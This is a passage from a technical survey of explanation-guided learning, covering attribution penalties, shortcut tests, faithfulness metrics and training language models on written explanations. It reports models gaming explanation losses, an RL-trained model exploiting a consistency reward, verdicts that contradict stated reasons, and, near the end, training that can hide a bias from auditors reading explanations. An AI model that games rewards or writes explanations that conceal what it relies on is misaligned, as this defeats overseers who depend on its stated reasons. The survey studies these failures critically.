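They built a stricter test by editing the model's input. If the answer to a question was "cat", they changed the object's description to that of a dog and accepted only "dog". UpDn scored 16.3% on this test. Training it on corrected inputs raised its score to 64.4%, but raised its accuracy on the unedited questions only from 40.1% to 41.7%. The ordinary test therefore barely detected a large change in what the model relied on. The improvement came from better training inputs and not from an explanation loss, so it supports the criticism of the tests more than it supports explanation-guided learning.

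### Where to expect a gain

The theory covers small datasets without a shortcut, where modest gains are plausible. These gains tend to shrink as labels are added, as they did in Pukdee and colleagues' artificial task. Even scarce data doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the survey's results with 100 images were mixed. Someone deciding whether to pay for annotations should also first try a regulariser that doesn't need them, since it may provide part of the benefit.

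Accuracy improves most when the training data contain a strong shortcut that fails on the test data, as with the pneumonia images. It helps if the shortcut has a definite location that an annotator can mark. But a general regulariser can also look like good guidance here, because anything that weakens the model's fit to the training data may also reduce its reliance on the shortcut. Training with shuffled or random annotations tests for this and requires no further annotation work. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a model that had learned to use the right evidence shouldn't need to do much worse in training to do better in testing.

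When data is plentiful and contains no shortcut, there is little reason to expect explanations to improve accuracy, and methods that constrain a network's internal features can reduce it considerably. Newer forms of guidance have done little to change this. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) describes classifiers trained on human annotations of the difference between the heatmaps for two classes. This didn't improve results on data like the training data. On unfamiliar data it helped with only one task, detecting synthetic faces, where AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.651.

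If the shortcut still predicts the label in the test data, accuracy will probably fall when the model stops using it, as happened with the sugar-beet network of Schramowski and colleagues. Smoothing may cause some of the loss, since Heo and colleagues argue that attribution penalties work only with strong smoothing, which itself reduces performance. A developer can distinguish these causes by also testing on images without the shortcut. Accuracy on those images should rise if the model has switched to better evidence, but it should fall on both test sets if the model is merely too smooth.

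## Testing whether the model's reasons have changed

Training on human explanations usually makes a network's heatmaps look more sensible, because the explanation loss rewards that. Checking whether the network now uses different evidence requires separate tests, which many papers omit. Gao and colleagues list 14 papers that compare explanations with human annotations but only eight that check faithfulness by altering the input. They write that most work still evaluates explanations separately from task performance.

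### How a large effect can have a tiny gradient

Suppose a skin-lesion network adds 4 × tanh(5 × x₂) to the logit for "benign", where x₂ is the intensity of the patch, from 0 (no patch) to 1 (a full patch). The tanh function is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 as its input grows, so a full patch adds almost 4. If the rest of the photograph contributes nothing, painting over the patch lowers the logit from 4 to 0 and the probability of "benign" from 98% to 50%.

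The gradient of the logit with respect to x₂ is 20 × (1 − tanh²(5 × x₂)). At x₂ = 1 this is about 0.004, and the squared penalty on it is 0.000013. If a network added 4 × x₂ to the logit instead, its logit would fall just as much when the patch disappeared. But its gradient would be 4 and its penalty 16, more than a million times larger.

Gradient descent can easily move towards this solution. If we replace the 5 with an adjustable steepness, k, and raise k from 1 to 3, the gradient on a benign photograph with a full patch falls from 1.68 to 0.12, while the logit rises from 3.05 to 3.98. Both losses fall as the network responds more sharply to the patch, without the usual conflict between them.

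On photographs without a patch, the gradient is 20, so a penalty applied there would catch the problem. But annotators mark patches only on photographs that have them. Marking the same spot on the other photographs wouldn't be enough, since the network could learn a response that is flat at both ends and steep in between, like the step-shaped one described earlier.

Heo and colleagues produced this failure in a small network trained on points in a plane, where only horizontal position was supposed to matter. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved overall, so vertical position still affected predictions. The boundary straightened only when they also penalised large weights.

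A small gradient can also mean that the network has become less sensitive to everything. Heo and colleagues trained networks on pictures that were half digit and half decoy. Under the gradient penalty, the median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023, but this was about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. A network trained to withstand changes to the decoy had a much larger decoy gradient, 6.7, but this was only about 5% of its digit gradient. Used alone, the two methods had accuracies of 46.2% and 47.6% on the worst digit, compared with 95.0% when combined.

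### Evidence hidden below the top layer

Language models can also satisfy the penalty by using unmarked words in layers that the explainer leaves out. Ferreira and colleagues looked for this in their film-review classifiers. They fine-tuned one language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, on 6,920 short snippets and penalised either top-layer attention or one of two explanations that cover the whole model, attention rollout and input × gradient. They trained every version 15 times from different random starts.

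They then tested each model with explainers they had not used in training, including ALTI and DecompX, two slower methods that trace how information from each word passes through the layers. Their main measure of agreement with people is the probability, in percent, that an explainer ranks a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one, so a random ordering scores 50. The table shows this agreement for five explainers, along with F1 on test snippets and average F1 on four other review collections.

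| Explainer penalised | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1, snippets | F1, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
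| Top-layer attention, with a ceiling | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, with a ceiling | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Input × gradient, with a ceiling | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Supervising top-layer attention raised its agreement with human explanations from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement rose by 5.5 points for the explainer ALTI and hardly changed for the other three explainers. Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer and found that it had changed only in the top layer. They conclude that the model was "hacking" the loss and that its lower layers were still using words that people had not marked.

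Rollout can pick up what top-layer attention misses. Suppose that in a lower layer, the position of "enchanting" gives 80% of its attention to the reviewer's name and 20% to itself. The top layer then gives all its attention to "enchanting", which is a perfect score for the explanation loss. Rollout averages each layer's attention with a direct link from every position to itself, then combines the layers. By this measure, the content at the position of "enchanting" is 40% name and 60% "enchanting". To improve this figure, training has to change the lower layer too.

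At ordinary weights, the penalties on rollout and input × gradient had very little effect. With the strict ceiling described earlier, the rollout penalty changed every explainer's score, including DecompX's, which rose from 57.5 to 81.3. It also lowered F1 by 3.3 points on the snippets and about 2 points on the other reviews. When the penalty was applied to top-layer attention, even a strict ceiling left most of the explainers' scores almost unchanged.

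The ordinary attention penalty had the best average F1 on the other reviews, although it had barely affected the other explainers. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of this gain came from fewer runs generalising badly. On one collection of long film reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 points to 2.4. Someone who saw only that the heatmaps and F1 had both improved might easily have concluded that the first improvement caused the second.

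The study uses explainers to infer which words the guided models rely on. It doesn't test this directly by removing unmarked words from the inputs and checking whether the predictions change, so its conclusions depend on how faithful the explainers are. DecompX and ALTI were the most faithful in removal tests on the unguided model. DecompX's scores didn't move with guidance, which is good evidence that the model's reasons stayed the same, but ALTI's rose, so a small real change is possible.

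The drop in F1 under the strict ceiling is harder to interpret. The snippets had no planted shortcut, and an algorithm chose the marked words, so some unmarked words may have been legitimate evidence. Making a model ignore unmarked words could reduce accuracy on these snippets and still be worthwhile on data where some of those words are misleading.

### Four measurements of the same networks

Dembinsky and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves so they could directly measure how much a model relied on them. They took small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, and pasted them onto photographic backgrounds from CIFAR-10. In one version of the data, a coloured square in the corner tended to match the class. In a second version, the type of background did, and in a third, a colour cast over the whole image did. The match held in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images,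 and a clean version had no shortcut.

They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer. Each used the four VisFIS terms separately and then together, with 20,000 training images and five runs for each weight. The four measurements were:

- accuracy when the shortcut was assigned at random;
- accuracy on the object alone and on the shortcut alone;
- the share of attribution on the object, according to six explainers;
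- the faithfulness of those explainers.

The second measurement gives a simple summary of reliance:

foreground preference = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

If a network recognises 80% of the objects on a plain background and picks the matching class for 30% of the shortcuts, its preference is the difference, 50 points. This figure can mislead when it is given without the two accuracies. If a network's accuracy falls from 80% to 55% on objects and from 60% to 20% on shortcuts, its preference rises from 20 to 35 points even though it has become much worse at recognising clothes. Training for uncertainty when the object is missing sometimes had a similar effect, lowering both accuracies.

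The unguided ResNet18 relied mainly on the corner square even when the square matched the class only half the time. It relied mainly on backgrounds and colour casts only when they strongly matched the class.

Foreground-only training gave the clearest improvements, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points and making the model rely more on the object. It worked best with squares and with backgrounds that strongly matched the class. The two attribution losses, which penalise attribution outside the object or align the whole map with it, raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. But they put up to 14 points more attribution on the object, averaged over settings. No method noticeably improved accuracy on clean data. The transformer's results supported the same general conclusions, with less room for improvement.

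The heatmaps also improved more with some explainers than others. Training used input gradients, and the improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are also based on gradients. It was weaker and less consistent with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which work by altering the input.

Two details of the design may favour foreground-only training. First, it trains on objects against the same plain average background used in the object-alone test, so some of its gain on that test could come from having trained on similar images. That can't explain its better accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts. Second, Dembinsky and colleagues tried no weight above 1 for the penalty on outside attribution, although this penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss. The usual rule is to choose a weight that makes the two losses similar in size, which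 would have required a much larger weight in some of those runs. They reply that small weights already changed the explanations and that the effect then levelled off, but a larger weight might still have changed the model's behaviour.

### Why the colour cast resisted

Foreground-only training does not remove a colour cast, because the cast covers the object too. If blue images in the training data are usually shirts, the network can classify the edited copy by colour, as it could the original, without learning the outline of the sleeves.

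Attribution losses have a similar problem because a network can detect the colour cast from pixels inside the shirt, which puts all its attribution where the annotator wanted it. The heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not whether the network used a pixel's colour or its contribution to the shirt's shape. On colour casts, the attribution losses were somewhat more competitive with foreground-only training, but their gains were still small and inconsistent.

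Training on copies of the images with randomly chosen colour casts would counter this shortcut more directly, because colour would no longer predict the label. The developer would first have to know about the cast, which an outline of the shirt wouldn't show.

### Why faithfulness could fall as behaviour improved

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels in steps of 5%, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked. Their score is

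Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

n is the number of steps. Lᵢ is 1 if the prediction stays the same through the first i steps of removing the lowest-ranked pixels, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is the same for removing the highest-ranked pixels. The cubed factor gives early steps much more weight. With 20 steps, the first step has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17. An explanation scores well if removing its top pixels quickly changes the prediction and removing its bottom pixels doesn't.

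A network that relies entirely on a small square can score very well on faithfulness, because its heatmap ranks the square first and removing it in one step changes the prediction. The heatmap correctly shows what the network relies on, even though the square is a bad reason for the prediction.

After guidance, the same network might use mostly the object and partly the square, while its heatmap highlights only the object. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels then removes the square early, which changes some predictions and lowers L. The score therefore falls even though the network has improved. Dembinsky and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for their results with a ResNet18 trained with all four terms on squares that matched the class 95% of the time. Its accuracy and its preference for the object improved, and its heatmaps moved to the object, but faithfulness fell for all the explainers,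 apparently because the heatmaps had changed more than the network's behaviour.

This account fits less well where the training never acted on a heatmap. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, foreground-only training improved accuracy and reliance, yet faithfulness again fell for all six explainers. This may be partly because evidence spread over a whole shirt is harder to destroy in one step than evidence in a small area. Foreground-only training could also get the network used to average-valued pixels, which the test inserts. This second explanation can't fully explain the drop, because a test that instead added random noise led to similar conclusions.

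### Removing what the explanation marks

A more common check on faithfulness is comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = probability of the predicted class given the full input − its probability after removing the highest-ranked features

Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted probability falls when the explainer's top-ranked features are removed. The sufficiency score instead keeps those features and removes the rest. Suppose a classifier gives "the romance was enchanting" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and its explainer ranks "enchanting" first. If the probability falls to 0.58 without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.32. Ying and colleagues average comprehensiveness across removals of the top 10%, 25% and 50% of features, so that it doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

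When a model is less confident to begin with, its confidence has less room to fall, which makes raw drops hard to compare before and after guidance. Ferreira and colleagues therefore divide the drop by the drop from removing everything. If the classifier in this example gives an empty input 0.50, the drop from removing everything is 0.40, and the normalised score is 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. A model that goes from 0.70 to 0.54, and also gives an empty input 0.50, has half the raw drop but the same normalised score.

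Comprehensiveness can be low even when the explanation is right. In "a moving, enchanting romance", removing "enchanting" may barely change the probability because "moving" is enough for the prediction. Like the sufficiency score, comprehensiveness also depends on how the model responds to unnatural inputs. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports similar sufficiency scores whether words are deleted or masked, which is some reassurance, but both kinds of input are still unnatural.

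### A procedure for testing a guided network

These studies suggest five checks, best run on several copies of each network trained from different random starts.

1. **Break the link between the shortcut and the label.** Measure accuracy on ordinary test data and on data where the shortcut no longer helps, and report each class separately. On skin photographs, Heo and colleagues' gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. A network that had merely become readier to answer "benign" would have shown the same pattern.

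2. **Show the network the evidence alone, then the shortcut alone.** Fill the missing area so that its outline doesn't give away the answer. In the training copies without an object, Dembinsky and colleagues covered it with a circle, since a shirt-shaped hole still looks like a shirt.

3. **Draw heatmaps with an explainer that training didn't use.** It should work differently from the training explainer. After a penalty on input gradients, occlusion is a harder test than SmoothGrad. Explanations also vary between ordinary networks with different random starts, and Ferreira and colleagues measured this variation before deciding how much guidance had changed.

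4. **Compute comprehensiveness for each explainer.** This helps the developer decide how much weight to give its heatmaps. It should be done again after training, because guidance can make an explainer less faithful.

5. **Train a control network on random masks.** Use masks of the same size and the same weight on the loss, then run all the other checks on this network too. Swapping masks between skin photographs may not be random enough, since lesions tend to be near the centre and a swapped outline would often cover much of the lesion.

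The earlier random-cue experiment showed that accuracy comparisons need this control, and tests of a model's reasons need it too. In Ying and colleagues' tests on computer-generated scenes, an ordinary model answered 48.8% of questions correctly when it received only the important objects. Training on random subsets of objects raised this to 73.6%, close to the 76.9% reached by training on subsets chosen using people's annotations. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model getting used to missing objects, but without the control it would have looked like better use of the evidence.

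Ying and colleagues also found that checks of this kind predicted out-of-distribution accuracy poorly. Across about 100 models, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.86 with out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 0.33 for accuracy on the important objects alone and 0.16 for stability when unimportant objects changed. Adding the reliance measures to ordinary accuracy didn't improve the prediction. The out-of-distribution data changed how common each answer was, so a model could ignore every irrelevant object and still fail by guessing answers that were common before the shift. The reliance checks may predict better when the shift removes the shortcut they measure, but they can't replace a shifted test set.

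### Reaching a verdict

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the developer from the earlier tuning example runs these checks on the skin-lesion network with α = 500, using 2,000 new photographs in which patches are equally common in both classes. For the patch-alone check, software paints skin over each lesion, and only the benign examples have patches. A network that guesses would therefore score 50%, and one that relies entirely on the patch would score 100%.

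| Check | Labels only | Real masks | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, patches as in training | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Accuracy, patches equally common | 71% | 81% | 74% |
| Accuracy on the lesion alone | 66% | 79% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the patch alone | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Foreground preference, in points | −28 | +6 | −18 |
| Attribution on the lesion, training explainer | 35% | 70% | 37% |
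| Attribution on the lesion, occlusion | 33% | 46% | 35% |
| Comprehensiveness, training explainer | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Confidence lost when the patch is painted over | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

When patches stop predicting the diagnosis, the network guided by real masks is ten points more accurate than the ordinary one. A network guided by random masks gains three points, so the information in the real masks accounts for about seven. The margin of error for that seven-point difference is about 2.6 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it, although repeated training runs would be needed to rule out a favourable random initialisation.

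The network relies less on the patch than before, but it still uses it. It reaches 73% accuracy from the patch alone, far above guessing, and loses some confidence when software paints over the patch. Its higher accuracy on the lesion alone suggests that it also uses the lesion better, so the foreground preference didn't rise only because the patch became less useful.

The change is smaller than the heatmap suggests. Attribution on the lesion doubles when measured with the training explainer but rises by only 13 points when measured with occlusion, and the training explainer's top pixels affect the prediction less than before. The developer can reasonably prefer this network for a clinic where patches are unrelated to the diagnosis, but shouldn't show doctors its heatmaps as proof that it ignores patches. If only the training explainer's attribution had improved, the heatmap could have looked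 just as good even though the guidance had failed.

### Where guidance does change the evidence

Dembinsky and colleagues' results with squares and backgrounds show that guidance can work when the shortcut is separable from the evidence, and they don't treat their results overall as a case against explanation-guided learning. In such cases, even a gradient penalty can change the model's behaviour. Heo and colleagues tested this on the sugar-beet leaves by replacing the background with a constant value. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% with labels alone, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with training on worst-case changes to the background.

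The target also has to contain the information the task requires. Hong and colleagues found that imprecise automatic masks could limit a classifier's performance. The physics-based target for locating crack tips, mentioned earlier, is more promising. An earlier network had focused on the path of the crack, where measurements of how the metal's surface had moved often contain errors. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, instead matched their networks' Grad-CAM++ maps to the stress field around the tip.

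They trained ten networks on each of two versions of this target and two deliberately misleading targets, which directed attention to corners of the image. This is a stricter test than comparing guided with unguided networks, because every target moved attention away from the crack path. On the least familiar data, networks guided by a yes-or-no map of high stress gave a usable prediction for 94% of images, compared with 86% for unguided networks and 78% and 85% for networks given the misleading targets. A prediction counted as usable if the network marked a single connected region, even if that region was in the wrong place.

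Both stress targets also made the explanations more faithful in a removal test, while both misleading targets made them less faithful. So an attribution loss can improve both predictions and faithfulness, at least when the target comes from physics. But when the stress map faded gradually instead of being yes-or-no, the share of usable predictions on the least familiar data fell to 67%, with large differences between runs, even though the validation loss was the same and the gain in faithfulness was similar. Talies and colleagues could see this drop only because they had tested the networks on data from a different experiment.

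## Written explanations in language models

A language model can explain an answer in sentences. For the review "the romance was enchanting", it might answer "positive" and add "the reviewer liked the romance". Developers can train the model on such explanations directly, without an explainer or second derivatives, because they are part of its output.

The explanation loss is then usually the negative log-likelihood of an explanation that a person wrote:

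explanation loss = −Σ ln p(word t | the input and the words before t)

Suppose the model gives the five words of "the reviewer liked the romance" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The loss is 0.69 + 0.92 + 1.61 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 4.02. The largest part comes from "liked", perhaps because the model would have written "enjoyed". The loss can therefore penalise harmless differences in wording along with real mistakes. An alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own explanation, a program or a second model scores how well it agrees with the human one, and training makes high-scoring explanations more likely.

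Neither version refers to how the model arrived at "positive". A network can achieve a low attribution loss without changing what it relies on, but the explainer still computes the attribution from the model. A written explanation is just another output, so a model that classifies reviews by the reviewer's name can learn to write about the romance while still using the name, and both losses will be low.

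### Before, after or beside the answer

The order of the outputs determines how the explanation could influence the answer. The formulas below use x for the input, y for the answer and e for the explanation, and omit the weight α.

If the model generates an explanation e before its answer y, the loss is −ln p(e | x) − ln p(y | x, e). The answer can then depend on the explanation, but it doesn't have to, because the model still has the input x. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, point out that people's free-form explanations often reveal the label. For example, "not all babies are blonde" is a typical reason for saying that one statement neither implies nor contradicts another. A model could therefore determine the label while generating the explanation and then copy it into the answer. The explanation and answer would then agree whatever evidence the model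 had used.

If the model explains after answering, the loss is −ln p(y | x) − ln p(e | x, y). The explanation cannot affect that answer, so it can only help during training, by improving parameters that both outputs share. The model also learns to justify whatever answer it has just given, even if it is wrong.

When a model predicts the answer y and the explanation e separately from the input x, the loss is −ln p(y | x) − ln p(e | x). Two small output layers take the same internal representation as input, but neither receives the other's output. The explanation therefore can't be tailored to the answer and can contradict it.

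### Early results on accuracy

By 2021, several groups had used human-written explanations to train language models to generate explanations as well as answers. Hase and Bansal reviewed four of these projects and found that none had improved task performance. They thought it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how well it did the task.

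Hase and Bansal used explanations as inputs. For each new example, a retriever finds explanations of similar training examples, and the classifier receives them along with the input. To learn when this works, they built an artificial task in which explanations were sure to contain useful information. Each example is a list of 20 integers. The first integer is an index that stands for four other numbers, and the second determines which two of the four to count. If index 962 stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27, and the second integer is 1, the label depends on whether the list contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation gives the index and its four numbers.

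With 5,000 training examples and 500 different indices, a RoBERTa language model had 62.2% accuracy without explanations and over 98% with them. Ten times as many examples without explanations gave only 87.1%. From variations on this task, Hase and Bansal derived six conditions for explanations to help:

1. The explanation gives the model information that it can't infer as well from the input alone.
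2. Some easily computed feature links a new example to the right explanations. When they removed the index from the inputs, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
3. Explanations of old examples are relevant to new ones.
4. The classifier can work out how to interpret the explanations.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts training.
6. The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts training.

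The fourth condition is the most relevant to shortcuts. In one version of the task, the correct pair of numbers and the irrelevant pair always predicted the same label during training. Explanations that named only the correct pair did not make the model rely on that pair alone. Accuracy stayed near 75%, which a model can reach by using both pairs. The model could not learn from the training data what the explanations were for, although a person would have understood immediately.

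Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from retrieved explanations on real data. They used e-SNLI and two other datasets, TACRED and SemEval, in which the model names the relation between two things in a sentence. With 10,000 TACRED training examples, explanations added 0.6 points, which could be chance, while doubling the training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.3 points. TACRED has only 169 explanations for about 68,000 training examples, but e-SNLI has one for every example, so a shortage of explanations can't be the whole reason. Hase and Bansal could not tell which of the six conditions had failed.

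They also expected explanations to become more useful for some tasks as language models got better at interpreting them. Some evidence now supports this. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models prompts containing worked examples, with and without explanations. Explanations often raised accuracy on classification tasks, and explanations from another language model were competitive with human ones. The effect on mathematics varied with the model and the explanation's source. The models only read the explanations in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that training on explanations would help.

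*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) compared models trained only to answer questions about images with models trained jointly on answers and human-written explanations. Joint training scored higher in six of seven comparisons, but five of the differences were half a point or less. Both larger gains came from one model, FME, whose accuracy on commonsense questions about film scenes rose from 35.7% to 48.9%. The most accurate model, e-UG, which picks an answer and then uses GPT-2 to write the explanation, gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

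Kayser and colleagues asked annotators whether each explanation justified the answer, given the image. One model, RVT, gave GPT-2 only the names of the objects in the picture, yet its explanations scored 62.8 out of 100, while two models with richer image information scored 59.2 and 60.1. The researchers attribute this to GPT-2's ability to write convincing explanations without using the image much, so judging explanations by how they read can be misleading. They also found that automatic measures of similarity to human explanations correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.29 at best. A reward based on similar wording would be a poor substitute for human judgement, and even the human ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

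### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

More recent work grades the content of explanations instead of their exact wording. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reward models, which evaluate a chatbot's responses so that developers can use the results to train it. Many newer reward models write out reasons before choosing the better of two responses, but their training usually rewards only the choice.

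In one example, a user asks for advertisements of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred the second response because the first left out the product's name, broke the limit and used hashtags, although they noted that the second omitted a required idea. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second response. o3's explanation included three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's included none and praised the response for using emoji and for labelling the advertisements as under 100 characters in a heading.

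Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually means that a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, which their experiments don't test for.

To build a training signal, they had GPT-5 split experts' written comments into lists of separate points. A second language model matches these one to one with the reward model's reasons, so a single vague reason can't count several times. The reward is

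(sum of the precision at each matching reason / number of human reasons) × verdict

where the verdict is 1 if correct and 0 if not. Precision at a given place in the list is the share of reasons up to that place that match. Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match. The precisions are 1 and 2/3, so a correct verdict earns (1 + 0.67)/4 = 0.42. If the matches were third and fourth instead, it would earn (0.33 + 0.50)/4 = 0.21. A wrong verdict earns nothing, and neither does a right one with no matching reasons.

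They trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and two with a reward for the verdict alone. The table gives accuracy on two sets of difficult comparisons and the share of human reasons that the trained models recovered.

| Measure | Verdict rewarded (%) | Reasons and verdict rewarded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14-billion-parameter model | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| JudgeBench, 14-billion-parameter model | 70.0 | 79.1 |
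| RM-Bench, 30-billion-parameter model | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30-billion-parameter model | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Human reasons recovered, same kind of data as in training | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 16.8 | 25.3 |

The accuracy gains are substantial and were measured on benchmarks separate from the training data. Training with the larger reward model also produced a better chatbot, which scored 69.1 on creative writing instead of 62.0. On hard general prompts, the gain from 19.1 to 21.2 was within the margin of error.

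The improvement in reasons transferred less well. The model already recovered 23.9% of human reasons on creative writing before this training, and rewarding reasons raised that by only 1.4 points. Most of the gap in the last row arises because rewarding verdicts alone made the model worse.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted them, which is direct evidence that a model can write good reasons first and still not base its verdict on them. Multiplying the scores for the reasons and the verdict makes the model produce both, but doesn't make the verdict depend on the reasons. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the content of the human explanations, because requiring any specific, well-ordered reasons might encourage more careful checking. Training with reasons shuffled between examples would help separate these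 two possible causes.

### Better descriptions and weaker ties to the evidence

Changing the evidence that a written reason cites is the most direct test of whether the reason matters. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied this test to models that judge whether an image is persuasive for a given message in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026). Untrained models often used a shortcut. For the message "make coffee at home", one model called a picture of a kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although people had found the picture unpersuasive.

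Larger models, not people, wrote the explanations used for training. Given the correct label, they wrote about each image from several angles, including the whole scene, particular details, and evidence that the image was not persuasive. Four smaller models then learned to write such an explanation before answering. Their balanced accuracy was 72.5% to 75.7%, compared with 72.1% to 74.6% after training on labels alone. When the researchers asked the label-trained models to explain first, balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points. Training on explanations therefore mainly taught the models to explain without losing accuracy.

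The share of explanations that were grounded, meaning that the image supported what they described, also rose from 61.5% to 79.3% on average. GPT-6-astra judged whether explanations were grounded. It agreed only moderately with human annotators and tended to be stricter. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer produced a higher share of grounded explanations on one of the four models and about the same share on another. The training explanations may have limited the improvement, since only about 80% to 86% of them were grounded.

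Lee and colleagues then measured sensitivity, how often a model became less confident after they weakened the evidence it had cited. GPT-5 turned each explanation into an editing instruction, which an image editor carried out. Sensitivity was highest before any training and lower after training on explanations, with a marked drop for LLaVA. After that training, the models described the pictures more accurately but, on average, cited evidence that mattered less to their answers.

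They suggest that this happened because the training explanations named so many visual details. A student that learns to mention the lighting, the cups and the background will mention some things that don't affect its answer. A test of the text alone would have missed the drop, but this measure is imperfect, because annotators judged only 74.9% of the edits successful and an edit can alter other parts of the image.

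In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a reward that compares a model's reasoning with its answer. They explicitly use "faithfulness" to mean only that the two agree, not that the reasoning reflects what the answer depended on. Their reward uses no human explanations, so in the terms of Gao and colleagues' survey it is closer to an explanation regulariser.

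Researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer questions about counting and spatial relations in images. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's accuracy rose during training, but its reasoning became less consistent with its answers. In a separate test, the researchers put a false statement at the start of existing models' reasoning. Some models then argued for the wrong answer but gave the right one.

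Rewarding the model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning agreed with that answer kept the two consistent. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with training examples meant to teach the model to resist misleading text, the model found a new shortcut. The prompts in these examples sometimes included a caption or the beginning of a line of reasoning, either of which could be correct or incorrect. A model that repeats a correct caption gets full reward, because its answer is right and its reasoning agrees with it. The model settled on this strategy and didn't learn to check the text against the image.

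### Marking words beside the verdict

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* describes a classifier that labels a whole prompt safe or unsafe before it reaches a chatbot, and has a separate output that labels every word. Context matters for both outputs, since "kill" is a warning sign in "how to kill someone" but not in "how to kill a computer process".

GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels. The researchers queried it twice about each prompt, asking once which words made the prompt safe and once which made it unsafe, so one query always contained a false assumption. They kept the word labels only if the model rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one, and then used the words that appeared in both replies. This gave word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. These labels agreed moderately with one person's labels for 150 prompts, and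 most differences were over where a phrase began and ended.

Joint training had mixed effects on screening. The researchers trained on each of three datasets and tested on all three, giving nine combinations. The largest version of the model beat a classifier trained only on whole prompts in all nine, by 0.1 to 8.7 points of F1. The medium-sized version did better in five, but on one dataset its F1 fell from 76.6 to 68.7, largely because it flagged too many safe prompts.

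The faithfulness test masked the words that the model had marked most confidently. On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, F1 fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked and to 37.8 with three. On WildGuardMix it fell only from 88.0 to 77.7 with three masked, so other words must have supported many of those verdicts. The classifier depends on the marked words to some extent, but this may have little to do with joint training. A request to kill someone is no longer clearly harmful without the word "kill", so the same masking would probably change the verdicts of a classifier that had never seen an explanation. Running the prompt-only classifier through the same test would show whether joint training makes a difference.

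### Relying on stated reasons

People may want to supervise a language model by reading its explanations, but training on how those explanations look can make them less informative, even if they become clearer and more sensible. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an auditor reads its explanations for signs that it uses applicants' postcodes. If training penalises explanations that mention postcodes, the model can lower the penalty by ignoring postcodes or just by leaving them out of the text. In the second case, the bias remains and the auditor loses the evidence of it.

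None of these experiments measured whether supervisors catch fewer problems after such training, but there is indirect evidence that convincing reasoning can be wrong. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took the reasoning that one model wrote for medical calculations, removed any statement of the answer, and gave it to other models. Sharing the reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. Fifteen researchers rated reasoning produced in four ways, and their ratings followed this agreement more closely than they followed accuracy.

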